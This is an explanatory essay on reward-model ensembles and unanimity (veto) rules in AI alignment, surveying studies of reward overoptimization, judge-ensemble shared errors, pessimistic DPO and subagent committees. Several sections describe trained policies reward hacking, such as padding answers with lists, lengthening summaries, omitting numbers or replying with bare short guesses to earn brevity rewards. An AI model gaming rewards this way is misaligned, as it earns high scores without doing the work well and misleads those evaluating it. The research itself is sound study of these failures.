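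Real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features, so changing one score changes others. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that unanimity can fail when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features. The following example adapts a simpler construction from Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*.

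Four answers have two features each. Two annotators care only about feature 1, and a third cares only about feature 2. More is better for all of them. They compare every pair, and the usual formula fits a linear reward:

| Answer | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.007 |
| Y | 1 | −1 | 0.48 |
| Z | 3 | −2 | 0.88 |

All three annotators prefer X to W, but the learned reward puts W first. The annotators disagree about every other pair. The options in those pairs differ much more in their features, so those pairs largely determine the two weights, which are about −0.09 and −0.58. X and W are so similar that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss.

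A more flexible reward model does not necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with neural networks that have one hidden layer of fixed width and limited weights. Their examples are worst cases and become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible. Developers also often train the features along with the weights, which the linear analysis leaves out.

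Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measured how often such reversals happen with real judgements. Their data came from groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. A linear reward fitted in the usual way to 500 topics reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences. Their method, which adds a penalty for each comparison the reward gets wrong, reduced this to 0.44%. They measured both rates on the comparisons they used to fit the rewards, so the rates for new statements could differ.

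Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. Real datasets are unlikely to meet this condition, but developers could choose or reweight comparisons to bring them closer to it.

Another option is to train a separate reward model for each annotator or principle and apply the unanimity rule to their scores. One annotator's comparisons then can't distort another's model. However, Hollender and Kraiczy show that limiting the size of the weights can reverse a preference even when there is only one annotator, so a committee member may still veto a change that the person it represents would welcome.

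## What have experiments with reward-model ensembles found?

Two studies from 2023 tested whether an ensemble of reward models prevents overoptimization in language models. The first found that ensembles almost entirely prevented it, while the second found that they only reduced it. Both studies compared several ways of combining the members' scores into one, but neither trained a policy under the unanimity rule.

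### The gold-model experiment

True quality is expensive to measure because it depends on what people would think of each answer. Coste and colleagues therefore used a design by Leo Gao and two co-authors in which a large reward model, the gold model, replaces human judgement. The gold model labels the training comparisons, and smaller reward models learn from those labels. The gold model's score for any answer then serves as that answer's "true" quality.

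The gold model had 7 billion parameters and the policy had 1.4 billion. In the main tests each small reward model had 44 million. The experiment ran as follows:

1. The policy wrote two answers to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model picked the better one.
2. In one version, the experimenters then flipped 25% of these labels at random, since human annotators disagree about that often.
3. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons. The five differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.
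4. They optimized answers against one reward model, or against all five under the mean rule, the minimum rule or the variance penalty.
5. The gold model scored the results.

Coste and colleagues used two optimization methods, best-of-n sampling and ordinary reinforcement learning. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates n answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. A larger n gives the reward model's mistakes more chances to affect the selection, and they went up to 12,500 answers per prompt.

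In best-of-n sampling, all three ensemble rules beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean rule still allowed overoptimization, so the true score eventually fell as n grew. The true score did not fall with the minimum rule or the variance penalty.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, the minimum rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, stopped it without a noticeable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that its final quality suffered. The mean rule fell in between, and with noisy labels it did best at a coefficient of 0.1.

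Disagreement among the members helps explain these results. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold during training under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Under the mean rule, the policy drifted towards answers that some members overrated. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member helped little.

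### Twenty-five reward models and human judgements

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels instead of the gold model's labels. Their three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the source article.

Eisenstein and colleagues also varied how much the ensemble members had in common. A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large body of text. They pretrained five copies from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each copy five times on the judgements for a task, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes. From these they built ensembles of five, some with members that all came from the same pretrained copy and some with members that each came from a different one.

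On ordinary test comparisons the 25 models were almost equally good. The largest ones matched human preferences about Reddit summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But they often picked different summaries as the best of 16. Two models with shared pretraining made the same pick 57% of the time, and two with separate pretraining did so 40% of the time.

The next table gives win rates for the largest reward models in best-of-n sampling, with n = 64 for summaries and n = 32 for the assistant. The chosen answer wins if an even larger reward model scores it above an ordinary answer from the same policy.

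| Reward used to choose | Reddit summaries (%) | Helpful assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3 | 77.9 |
| Shared pretraining, minimum | 86.8 | 78.8 |
| Shared pretraining, mean | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| Separate pretraining, minimum | 88.3 | 79.2 |
| Separate pretraining, mean | 90.0 | 81.6 |

Every ensemble beat the single model, and separate pretraining helped more than shared pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum rule was worse overall. It slightly beat the mean only with smaller reward models on the Reddit task, for example by 72.7% to 72.1% at the smallest size with separate pretraining.

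Reinforcement learning pushed the policy further, and overoptimization appeared. These are average quality scores for the helpful assistant, trained with the smallest reward models. The larger reward model again acted as judge, and a lower KL penalty means stronger optimization:

| KL penalty | Single model | Shared pretraining, mean | Separate pretraining, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
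| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Quality eventually fell in all three columns, but it fell later and less sharply when the ensemble members were pretrained separately. With the largest reward models, the separately pretrained ensemble was still improving at a penalty of 0.01. The model used to judge quality may have scored the outputs too highly, because it was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensemble members. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons, showed more overoptimization.

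Eisenstein and colleagues then looked at what the trained policies wrote, using a mean-rule ensemble with separate pretraining. They identified five reward hacks, which are habits that earn a high score without making the answers better:

- The assistant put about 50% of its answers in list form. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people had preferred and rejected them equally often.
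- Reddit summaries doubled in length. People had preferred longer summaries only slightly.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The same news summaries left out numbers, which is a way of avoiding mistakes.

The ensemble did not prevent these habits because all its members rewarded them. Policies trained on just one member picked up the same habits. The evidence is a little weaker for lists, since only three of the five members pushed them to about 50% when used alone. A veto would not have prevented a habit that raised every member's score.

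### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is the labels. Random flips make a reward model erratic without favouring features such as length or lists, so five models trained with different seeds will often overrate different answers. But human annotators have consistent leanings, such as a mild preference for longer summaries, which every member of the ensemble can learn and exaggerate.

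The gold-model design can also hide such habits. Coste and colleagues' gold model had itself learned from human preferences. If it had learned to score answers higher for containing lists, a policy that wrote more lists would have appeared to improve in true quality.

The amount of training may matter too. Coste and colleagues tracked quality during runs of 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each KL penalty, roughly until the policy stopped changing. A longer run gives a policy more time to find a flaw that the ensemble members share. Diversity among the members can't explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues got the more encouraging result with members that shared their pretraining.

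The two studies' findings on the minimum and the mean are easier to reconcile. The minimum rule helped Coste and colleagues most when the labels were noisy and the reward models tiny. In the second study, it beat the mean only with smaller models. It seems to help when individual members are erratic and to reduce quality slightly when they are fairly reliable. The second study is the better guide to whether ensembles eliminate overoptimization in practice, because developers train reward models on human judgements rather than a gold model's labels.

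### When one reward is easier to earn

In both studies, the ensemble members were different estimates of the same quantity. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, instead studied separate objectives, such as getting a mathematics problem right and keeping the answer short. Training still went wrong, even though a program checked both rewards exactly and left no estimation errors for the policy to exploit.

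Their theorem explains one way this happens. Suppose the policy can follow either of two strategies:

- The easy strategy always earns the brevity reward. With probability η (eta) the answer is also correct.
- The careful strategy earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise it earns correctness alone with probability ρ (rho), or nothing.

Take η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let the training reward be the average of the two. The easy strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The careful strategy earns 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.505. The easy strategy wins although it is correct only 10% of the time, against 91% for the careful one. In general its lead is

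(1 − η)(1 − ρ) × (credit for one reward alone − credit for none)

which is positive whenever η and ρ are below 1. Li and colleagues prove that training then ends with the easy strategy, whatever the policy did at first. The proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one. It follows the average course of training under GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt, and leaves out random variation.

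A strict AND rule gives credit only when an answer earns both rewards, so the theorem does not cover it. In the model above, both strategies earn 0.1 under this rule, so it does not favor the careful one. Li and colleagues also tested the rule in practice, taking the minimum of two rewards, each 0 or 1.

The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. Pass@4 is the share of problems that at least one of four attempts solves. In the first test, answers under 200 tokens earned the extra reward (a token is a word or part of one). In the second, any negative final answer earned it, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer.

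| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average tokens | Brevity: correct and short | Negative answers: pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.003 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.118 | 0.634 |
| Sum of both | 0.220 | 9 | 0.207 | 0.041 |
| Strict AND | 0.219 | 9 | 0.205 | 0.051 |
| Gated rule | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 | 0.632 |

The model learned to reply with a bare guess of about nine tokens, both when the rewards were summed and when they were combined with a strict AND. The strict AND did no better than the sum, even though it gives no reward for a short wrong answer.

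The column for correct and short answers helps to explain this failure. It measures exactly what the strict AND rewards, and the gated policy scores 0.332 on it, against 0.205 for the policy trained on the strict AND. The gated policy would therefore earn more reward under the strict AND, but training on the strict AND didn't find it. This is probably because a guess is always short and sometimes right, so guessing earns reward from the start, while a long correct solution earns nothing and the model has no reason to keep working problems out.

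The gated rule, which Li and colleagues call Trust-Anchored Gating, rewards those long solutions. A wrong answer earns 0, a correct but long one 0.5, and a correct and short one 1, so only correctness acts as a veto. To choose which reward should be the veto, Li and colleagues trained the model briefly on each reward alone and picked the one that changed the policy least, which was correctness every time.

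Giving brevity a small weight was less reliable. With a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, training collapsed in three of four mathematics tests on two Qwen models. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which can cancel the weight. For example, if none of the eight answers in a group is correct and two are short, each short answer gets an advantage of 1.73 whether the weight on brevity is 0.1 or 1.

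The strict AND had mixed results elsewhere. In the negative-answer test, a smaller Qwen model stalled at a pass@4 of 0.387 without collapsing, compared with 0.481 for training on correctness only. Two Llama models under a brevity reward kept 55% to 62% single-attempt accuracy, compared with 77% for correctness only. With the reward for negative answers, pass@4 fell from 0.811 to 0.083 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.873 to 0.235 in the larger one, while training on correctness only raised it above 0.9 in both.

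Whether a unanimity rule would have prevented the guessing depends on the baseline. Before training, 4.9% of the 4-billion-parameter model's single attempts were correct and 1.1% were short. After training on the strict AND, 20.5% were correct and all were short, so a committee comparing average scores would have accepted the guessing policy in place of the starting model. If the baseline had been the policy trained only on correctness, with 50.3% correct and 19.9% short, the committee would have vetoed both the guessing policy and the gated policy, which got 43.8% right, because both were correct less often than the baseline.

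### The ensemble minimum in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. It makes preferred answers more likely and rejected answers less likely, relative to a reference policy. The trained policy contains an implicit reward, equal up to an offset to

β × log(policy's probability / reference probability)

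where β sets how strongly training pulls the policy towards the reference. DPO can overoptimize too, because it trusts this reward even where the comparisons are few.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the minimum rule to these implicit rewards. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. It then searches for the policy that maximizes the lowest implicit reward minus a KL penalty. If offsets are ignored, the reference probabilities cancel, and the solution gives each answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any ensemble member gives it.

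Suppose two members assign these probabilities to three answers:

| Answer | Member 1 | Member 2 | Lowest | PEPO's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 60% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 20% |

PEPO favours B, to which both members give a fairly high probability, though neither ranks it first. Averaging the members would put B last, at 30%. The full method also corrects for offsets by subtracting from each member's rewards that member's average reward on answers in the other members' data.

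There are too many possible answers to list them all and find the lowest probability for each, so PEPO draws an answer from one member. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability the drawing member gives it. In the example, it accepts half of all draws. It needs more draws when the members disagree more. Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could reply "I do not know" after too many rejected draws, but they leave this for future work. In their main experiments, they used a faster approximation that takes the minimum one token at a time.

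Experiments with PEPO used models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback, a set of comparisons between answers from many language models. Each trained model was scored by how often it beat its starting model on a standard set of instructions. Models trained with ordinary DPO improved for a few passes through the data and then got markedly worse. Those trained with PEPO improved and then levelled off when the ensemble had two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more members made the two smaller models worse, because each member had less data to learn from.

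At each method's best point, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral. The better of two other cautious forms of DPO won 70.7% and 82.8%. Those two methods train a single policy, so the comparison does not separate the effect of taking the minimum from the effect of having several members.

Barla and colleagues also prove that PEPO avoids overoptimization when the prompts and answers form a finite table. In that setting, it performs nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if other answers are missing from the data. But the proof requires 41 ensemble members even for 100 prompts with ten possible answers each and a 10% risk of failure. The experiments used two or three, so the theorem does not explain their success.

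### Other kinds of caution

Besides the minimum rule, another form of caution is to keep a policy close to its reference. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this can make later reward hacking worse. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher β keeps the policy closer to its reference, then continued training each version against the mean of three reward models. They measured true quality by accuracy on school mathematics problems, and damage by adding up the amounts by which growth in the reward exceeded growth in accuracy. The damage was 31.1 at the lowest β, 43.0 at the middle one and 145.8 at the highest.

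This evidence is weak. Three values would come out in increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues tested only one family of models. The KL penalty in the second stage also grew with β, so the three runs differed in more than their starting policies.

The damage measure is also doubtful. It divides each quantity by its starting value and ignores periods when accuracy grew faster than the reward. In the lowest-β run, the gap between the two reached about minus three million, which is roughly what the formula would give if accuracy started at zero and later rose to about a third. In that case, most of the run would count as free of damage regardless of how the policy behaved.

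The measurements also don't support the proposed explanation that a high β narrows the range of a policy's answers and so leads it towards the reward models' blind spots. The policies' outputs were almost equally varied at all three settings. The high-β answers were slightly closer to the reward models' training data, and the ensemble members disagreed about them somewhat more. The result is a reason to test whether cautious early training stays safe later, but it doesn't establish that such training fails.

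Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, achieve caution with one reward model instead of an ensemble by penalizing unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. It predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward. Unlike an ensemble, this penalty can lower the score of an unusual answer that several reward models would all overrate.

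Yu and colleagues tested the penalty in best-of-n sampling on the same kind of school mathematics problems. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. Adding the penalty raised accuracy at 512 candidates to 81.1%. On two harder sets of problems, the penalty alone did better than the penalty combined with the reward model's score (22.1% against 11.0% on one set), which suggests that the reward model was reducing accuracy there.

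A novelty penalty lowers an answer's score for being unfamiliar, whether or not the answer is better. A refusal to change under this penalty would therefore look much like status-quo attachment, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a preference gap.

### Robust answers and missing preferences

The rules in these experiments can make a policy more robust to faulty rewards, but they all merge the members' scores into a single number and so leave no preference gaps.

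Even PEPO, whose output can look undecided, works this way. If one member gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.1 and 0.9, PEPO chooses each answer half the time. This even split is a tie, because sweetening the first answer, by raising both members' rewards for it by the same amount, makes PEPO choose it more often.

The experimenters measured gold scores, win rates and accuracy, all of which concern the quality of a policy's answers. They did not test whether a trained policy choosing between two options would change its choice if one option were slightly improved. Two policies could have the same win rate even if one ranked every pair of answers and the other left many pairs unranked.

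## What happens when members share an error or one always objects?

The members of a unanimity committee can all approve a bad change, as when every reward model in an ensemble rewarded needless lists. Almost every good change can also draw an objection from at least one member. Adding members does little to prevent shared errors and makes it even harder for good changes to pass.

### Shared and individual errors

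Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate the errors that members share from the errors that each makes alone. Leaving offsets aside, member i gives answer y the score

rᵢ(y) = q(y) + c(y) + uᵢ(y)

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error common to all members, and uᵢ is member i's own error. If every member overrates lists by a point, that point belongs to c.

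Averaging the scores of J members shrinks the individual errors but not the shared one. If the errors are unrelated to one another,

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Suppose both variances are 0.5. Each member's total error then has a variance of 1, and the correlation ρ between any two members' errors is 0.5. Five members have an average error with a variance of 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Independent members would achieve this with a committee of 1/0.6, or 1.67. The general formula is

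effective committee size = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

As J grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so no number of members with a correlation of 0.5 counts as more than two.

Correlations in real committees seem to be about this high. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a committee of four reward models from three model families has an effective size of about 1.5. They measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes can look like shared errors, so the true figure could be higher. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families judge whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives an effective size of 2.18 and a ceiling of about 2.6. With only five judges, the effective size was already 1.96.

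Effective size describes the error in an average. A veto fails when every member is wrong at once, and pairwise correlations do not determine how often that happens. Suppose three members are each wrong half the time, and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. The correlation between any two is then zero, so the formula gives an effective size of three. If either nobody or exactly two members are wrong each time, the three are never all wrong together. If either exactly one or all three are wrong each time, they are all wrong together 25% of the time.

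Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this point for any committee of three or more and measures joint failures among 67 models. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard model based on pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The models may have given different wrong answers, so a committee of them would not necessarily have agreed on one. Kohli's data are closer to a unanimous vote. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of 1,000 items, and 90.9% of those verdicts matched the human majority, compared with 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of the mismatches may be reasonable minority readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagreed on.

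### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Suppose five members all score a new answer one point above the baseline. Their scores are the same whether the answer is really one point better or is one point worse and every member overrates it by two.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalizes this example. If we add any function h(y) to the true quality q and subtract it from the shared error c, where h averages zero over the policy's answers, every score stays the same. So does anything calculated from the scores, including the committee's verdict. Collecting more scores therefore cannot separate q from c. Measuring disagreement cannot either, because the expected variance among the members' scores is Var(u) × (J − 1)/J, which does not depend on c.

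Detecting a shared error therefore requires either outside evidence or an assumption about how the members should behave. For example, the order of two answers should not affect which one a judge prefers, so reversing the order can expose a bias that every judge has. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), this reversal changed 32% of a small model's verdicts and 14.7% of a much stronger model's. But most shared errors, such as a preference for long answers, have no test this simple.

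### How search finds shared errors

Optimization makes shared errors more dangerous because it selects for them. Suppose a committee uses the mean rule to pick the best of K answers. Afrin and Shihab assume that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance v. Their bound on the error follows from three steps:

1. The chance that one answer's average error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v).
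2. The chance that any of the K answers has such an error is at most K times as large.
3. This limit equals 1 when t = √(2v log K). Larger errors quickly become unlikely.

They prove that, apart from offsets, the expected error of the answer chosen from K candidates is at most √(2v log K). The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K answers, is at most twice that. With five members and v = 0.6, the limit on the error is 1.8 for 16 answers and 2.6 for 256. Adding any number of members with the same correlation would lower these limits only to 1.7 and 2.4. Five independent members would lower them to 1.1 and 1.5.

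Simulations with normally distributed errors stayed within these limits in all 120 combinations of committee size, correlation and K. The average quality loss never exceeded 12% of its limit, so the guarantee is very conservative.

The theorem covers averages, but repeated proposals also raise the chance that a bad change gets past a veto. If a shared error leads all members to approve 1% of bad changes, a search that tries 100 unrelated bad changes has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved.

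### Using two outside measures of quality

One way to estimate each member's error is to subtract an outside measure, such as a human rating or a test of whether a program runs, from that member's score. But the outside measure has errors too, and subtracting it puts the same errors into every member's estimate, where they look exactly like errors the members share.

Afrin and Shihab address this by using two outside measures whose errors are unrelated. For each answer, they calculate the committee's apparent error against each measure and multiply the two results. They then average the products over many answers. The measures' own errors cancel out, leaving the variance of the committee's error, including the part its members share. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one noisy measure and 0.623 with two.

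The remedy has not yet worked on real data. Afrin and Shihab tried it on school mathematics problems, using an exact check of the final answer and a separate reward model as the two measures. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimated variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the resulting guarantee ruled out nothing. They estimate that a useful guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs. Two suitable measures are also hard to find for open-ended work, where no exact check exists. On open-ended prompts, two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of −0.21, so they tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

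The same mathematics problems were also used to test the rules for combining scores. Five reward models each scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems. The minimum rule selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean rule for 12, and the best single model for 9. These differences are too small to show which rule is better. Compared with the average single model, the five-member mean chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often and overrated its choices less. The policy that wrote the answers was right only about 3% of the time, so the results may not apply to stronger models.

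### The cost of a veto

If each member independently approves a good change with probability 0.9, a committee of J members approves it with probability 0.9 to the power J. The table compares this with the committee's chance of approving a bad change when a shared error makes all members approve 1% of bad changes and each member independently approves 10% of the rest.

| Members | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved |
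|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 59% | 1.001% |
| 20 | 12% | 1.000% |

A committee of twenty members blocks most of the good changes that a committee of five would approve, and it gives almost no extra protection. For all twenty to approve 90% of good changes, each member would have to approve 99.5% of them.

A committee blocks fewer good changes when its members' objections are correlated. If twenty members always objected to the same good changes, the committee would approve 90% of good changes, just as one member does. A committee of near-copies therefore rarely blocks a good change that one of them would approve, but it also offers little more protection than one member.

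*PPTBench* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much requiring unanimity lowers scores in a benchmark where AI agents rebuild scientific diagrams as editable slides. A judge model examined each slide three times, and a slide normally passed with at least two approvals. Of GPT-6 Astra's 2,500 attempts, 1,806 passed under this majority rule. Requiring all three approvals rejected 161 of those, or 9%. Astra's average score at its best setting fell from 77.34 to 70.20, and the drop at the other four settings ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 points.

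Some of those 161 rejections may have been correct. In a separate check of 200 slides from various models, a majority of the judge's votes passed 65, and most human reviewers would have failed 12 of those. The three votes came from the same model, so they differed only through random variation. A committee of different judges would probably object more often.

### A committee that approves nothing

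In theory, a committee can be so diverse that it vetoes every change. This result comes from work on agents that do not know which environment they are in, where an environment is a rule that determines what an agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. Each possible environment is like a committee member whose score for a policy is the reward that policy would earn there.

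A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) that a policy that maximizes a weighted average of its rewards across all environments is Pareto optimal. He regarded Pareto optimality as a minimum requirement for a good agent.

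Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this requirement excludes nothing if the environments include every one that a computer could simulate. Suppose someone proposes replacing the current policy with another that is supposed to be a Pareto improvement:

1. The two policies must behave differently after some sequence of events. At that point, the current policy takes some action more often than the new one does. Say it opens a door 70% of the time, and the new policy does so 40% of the time.
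2. Construct an environment that reproduces those events, then pays 1 at every later step if the agent opens the door and 0 if it does not. Leike calls this a "buddy environment".
3. Once the policies reach the door, the current policy expects 0.7 per step and the new one expects 0.4. The new policy does worse in this environment, so it is not a Pareto improvement.
4. A short program can simulate this environment, because it only has to store one sequence of events and one action. The environment therefore belongs to the committee.

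The argument applies to any current policy, including a harmful one, so a committee with a member for every computable environment would keep whatever policy it started with. Excluding complicated environments would not help much, because buddy environments need only a finite number of internal states. Developers would instead have to exclude members based on what those members reward.

Real ensembles are far from this extreme because their members learn from similar human judgements and agree about many answers. But the theorem shows why more preference gaps are not always better. The all-inclusive committee has a gap between any two policies that behave differently, so it can never prefer a useful policy to a useless one. Thornley's proposal for shutdown, by contrast, requires gaps only between runs of different lengths.

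Averaging over the environments restores a ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. Leike shows that, for almost any computable policy, some choice of weights makes an agent stick to it. Most of the weight goes to environments that behave normally while the agent follows the policy but give no reward ever again once it deviates. The agent then abandons the policy only if it expects almost no reward from continuing. This agent has complete preferences and refuses to change because it expects change to be disastrous, although its refusals could look like attachment to the status quo.

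### Which kinds of diversity help?

When members estimate the same quality, they are useful to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli's nine judges show that using models from different companies does not guarantee this. Varying how the judges work may also help. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), groups of three different models that could also differ in other design settings had 37.0% less bias than a single judge when rating sentiment, and 34.6% less when rating toxicity. They always did better than groups in which only the model varied. These are reductions in average bias, so all three judges could still share some errors.

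Members also need to be similarly good. Chen found that, on a set of hard questions, a majority vote among three models was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the best of the three, because the weaker models outvoted the best one. Among models of similar accuracy, a group of three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. A weak member does more damage under a unanimity rule, because it can block a change alone. If four members each approve 99% of good changes and a fifth approves only 60%, the committee approves 58% of good changes.

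Separate objectives can produce lasting differences in preference, but each one adds another possible veto. An extra objective is worth having only if it protects something that would be lost by optimizing only the others.

### Do weaker thresholds keep preference gaps?

A committee can reduce vetoes by requiring approval from fewer than all its members. Under the table's assumptions, with five members, requiring four approvals instead of five raises the share of good changes that pass from 59% to 92%. The share of bad changes that pass rises only from 1.001% to 1.05%.

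In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule on AI-written feedback for students' programs. Fourteen language models judged whether each comment was valid. Most of them approved over 96% of valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of invalid ones. The best rule rejected a comment if at least four judges objected. It caught 30.9% of invalid comments, compared with 19.2% under majority voting, and approved 95.5% of valid ones. It still approved more than two-thirds of the invalid comments, because most judges were lenient about the same mistakes. Jain and colleagues also chose the threshold of four using the same human labels they tested the rule on, so it may do less well on new data.

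*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes an algorithm with an adjustable threshold, s, for models that write answers. The algorithm draws an answer from one of k models and checks the probability each model gives it. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. After a fixed number of rejected draws, it abstains. With s = 1, accepted answers follow the same distribution as in PEPO, and a single model can block an answer by giving it zero probability. With s = k, the algorithm accepts every draw.

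A voting threshold below unanimity can still leave preference gaps. If a rule requires four votes out of five and the members split three to two over A and C, it ranks neither option above the other, and a small improvement to one of them may not change anyone's vote. A simple majority would rank the pair unless some member scored the two options equally.

But these gaps are less secure than those of a unanimity committee. Suppose the five members rank five options as follows, from best to worst:

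| Member | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, C, D, E, A |
| 3 | C, D, E, A, B |
| 4 | D, E, A, B, C |
| 5 | E, A, B, C, D |

Four members prefer A to B, four prefer B to C, and so on down to E, which four members prefer to A. A committee that holds A and requires four votes would refuse to swap it directly for C, which only two members prefer. Yet it would accept E for A, then D for E, C for D, B for C, and A for B, ending where it started. A dealer could charge a small fee for each trade, as with the stamp collector. The same construction works for any number of members if there are at least as many options as members, so only full unanimity rules out such cycles in general.

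A committee can avoid this problem by averaging the rival estimates of each objective, then requiring that no objective's average falls and at least one rises. A single erratic estimate is then less likely to block a good change, while conflicts between objectives still leave some options unranked. The rule still requires unanimity across objectives, so cycles remain impossible. Averaging would not remove an error shared by all the estimates of one objective.

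## Would the members trade until the committee's preferences are complete?

A veto can block a change that would hurt one member a little and help another a lot. If two members each hold such a veto against the other, both can gain by giving up their vetoes. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that the members of a unanimity committee would make such deals until the committee's preferences were complete.

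### A contract to waive vetoes

Their example has two subagents, David and John, who share a pizza:

| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite, so the pair has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two.

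The pair starts with mushroom or anchovy, at even odds, and then receives one offer, which is anchovy or pepperoni, also at even odds. That makes four equally likely cases:

| Start | Offer | Result with vetoes | Result without vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | Anchovy | Mushroom (John vetoes) | Anchovy |
| Mushroom | Pepperoni | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy | Anchovy |
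| Anchovy | Pepperoni | Anchovy (David vetoes) | Pepperoni |

If both keep their vetoes, David's average utility is 2.25 and John's is 1.75. Suppose instead that, before either knows which pizza they will start with, John agrees to waive his veto in the first case if David waives his in the last. David's average rises to 2.5 and John's to 2. They eat anchovy half the time either way, but in the other half the deal replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

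Neither John nor David would waive a veto alone. John's average would fall to 1.5 if only he did so, and David's would fall to 2 if only he did.

The odds will not usually balance so neatly, so the general form of the contract is randomized. Let John waive his veto with probability x and David with probability y. Their gains are then

David: (2x − y)/4

John: (2y − x)/4

and both are positive whenever y is more than half of x and less than twice x. If David's case came up twice as often as John's, David could waive his veto half the time, which would keep the share of anchovy the same.

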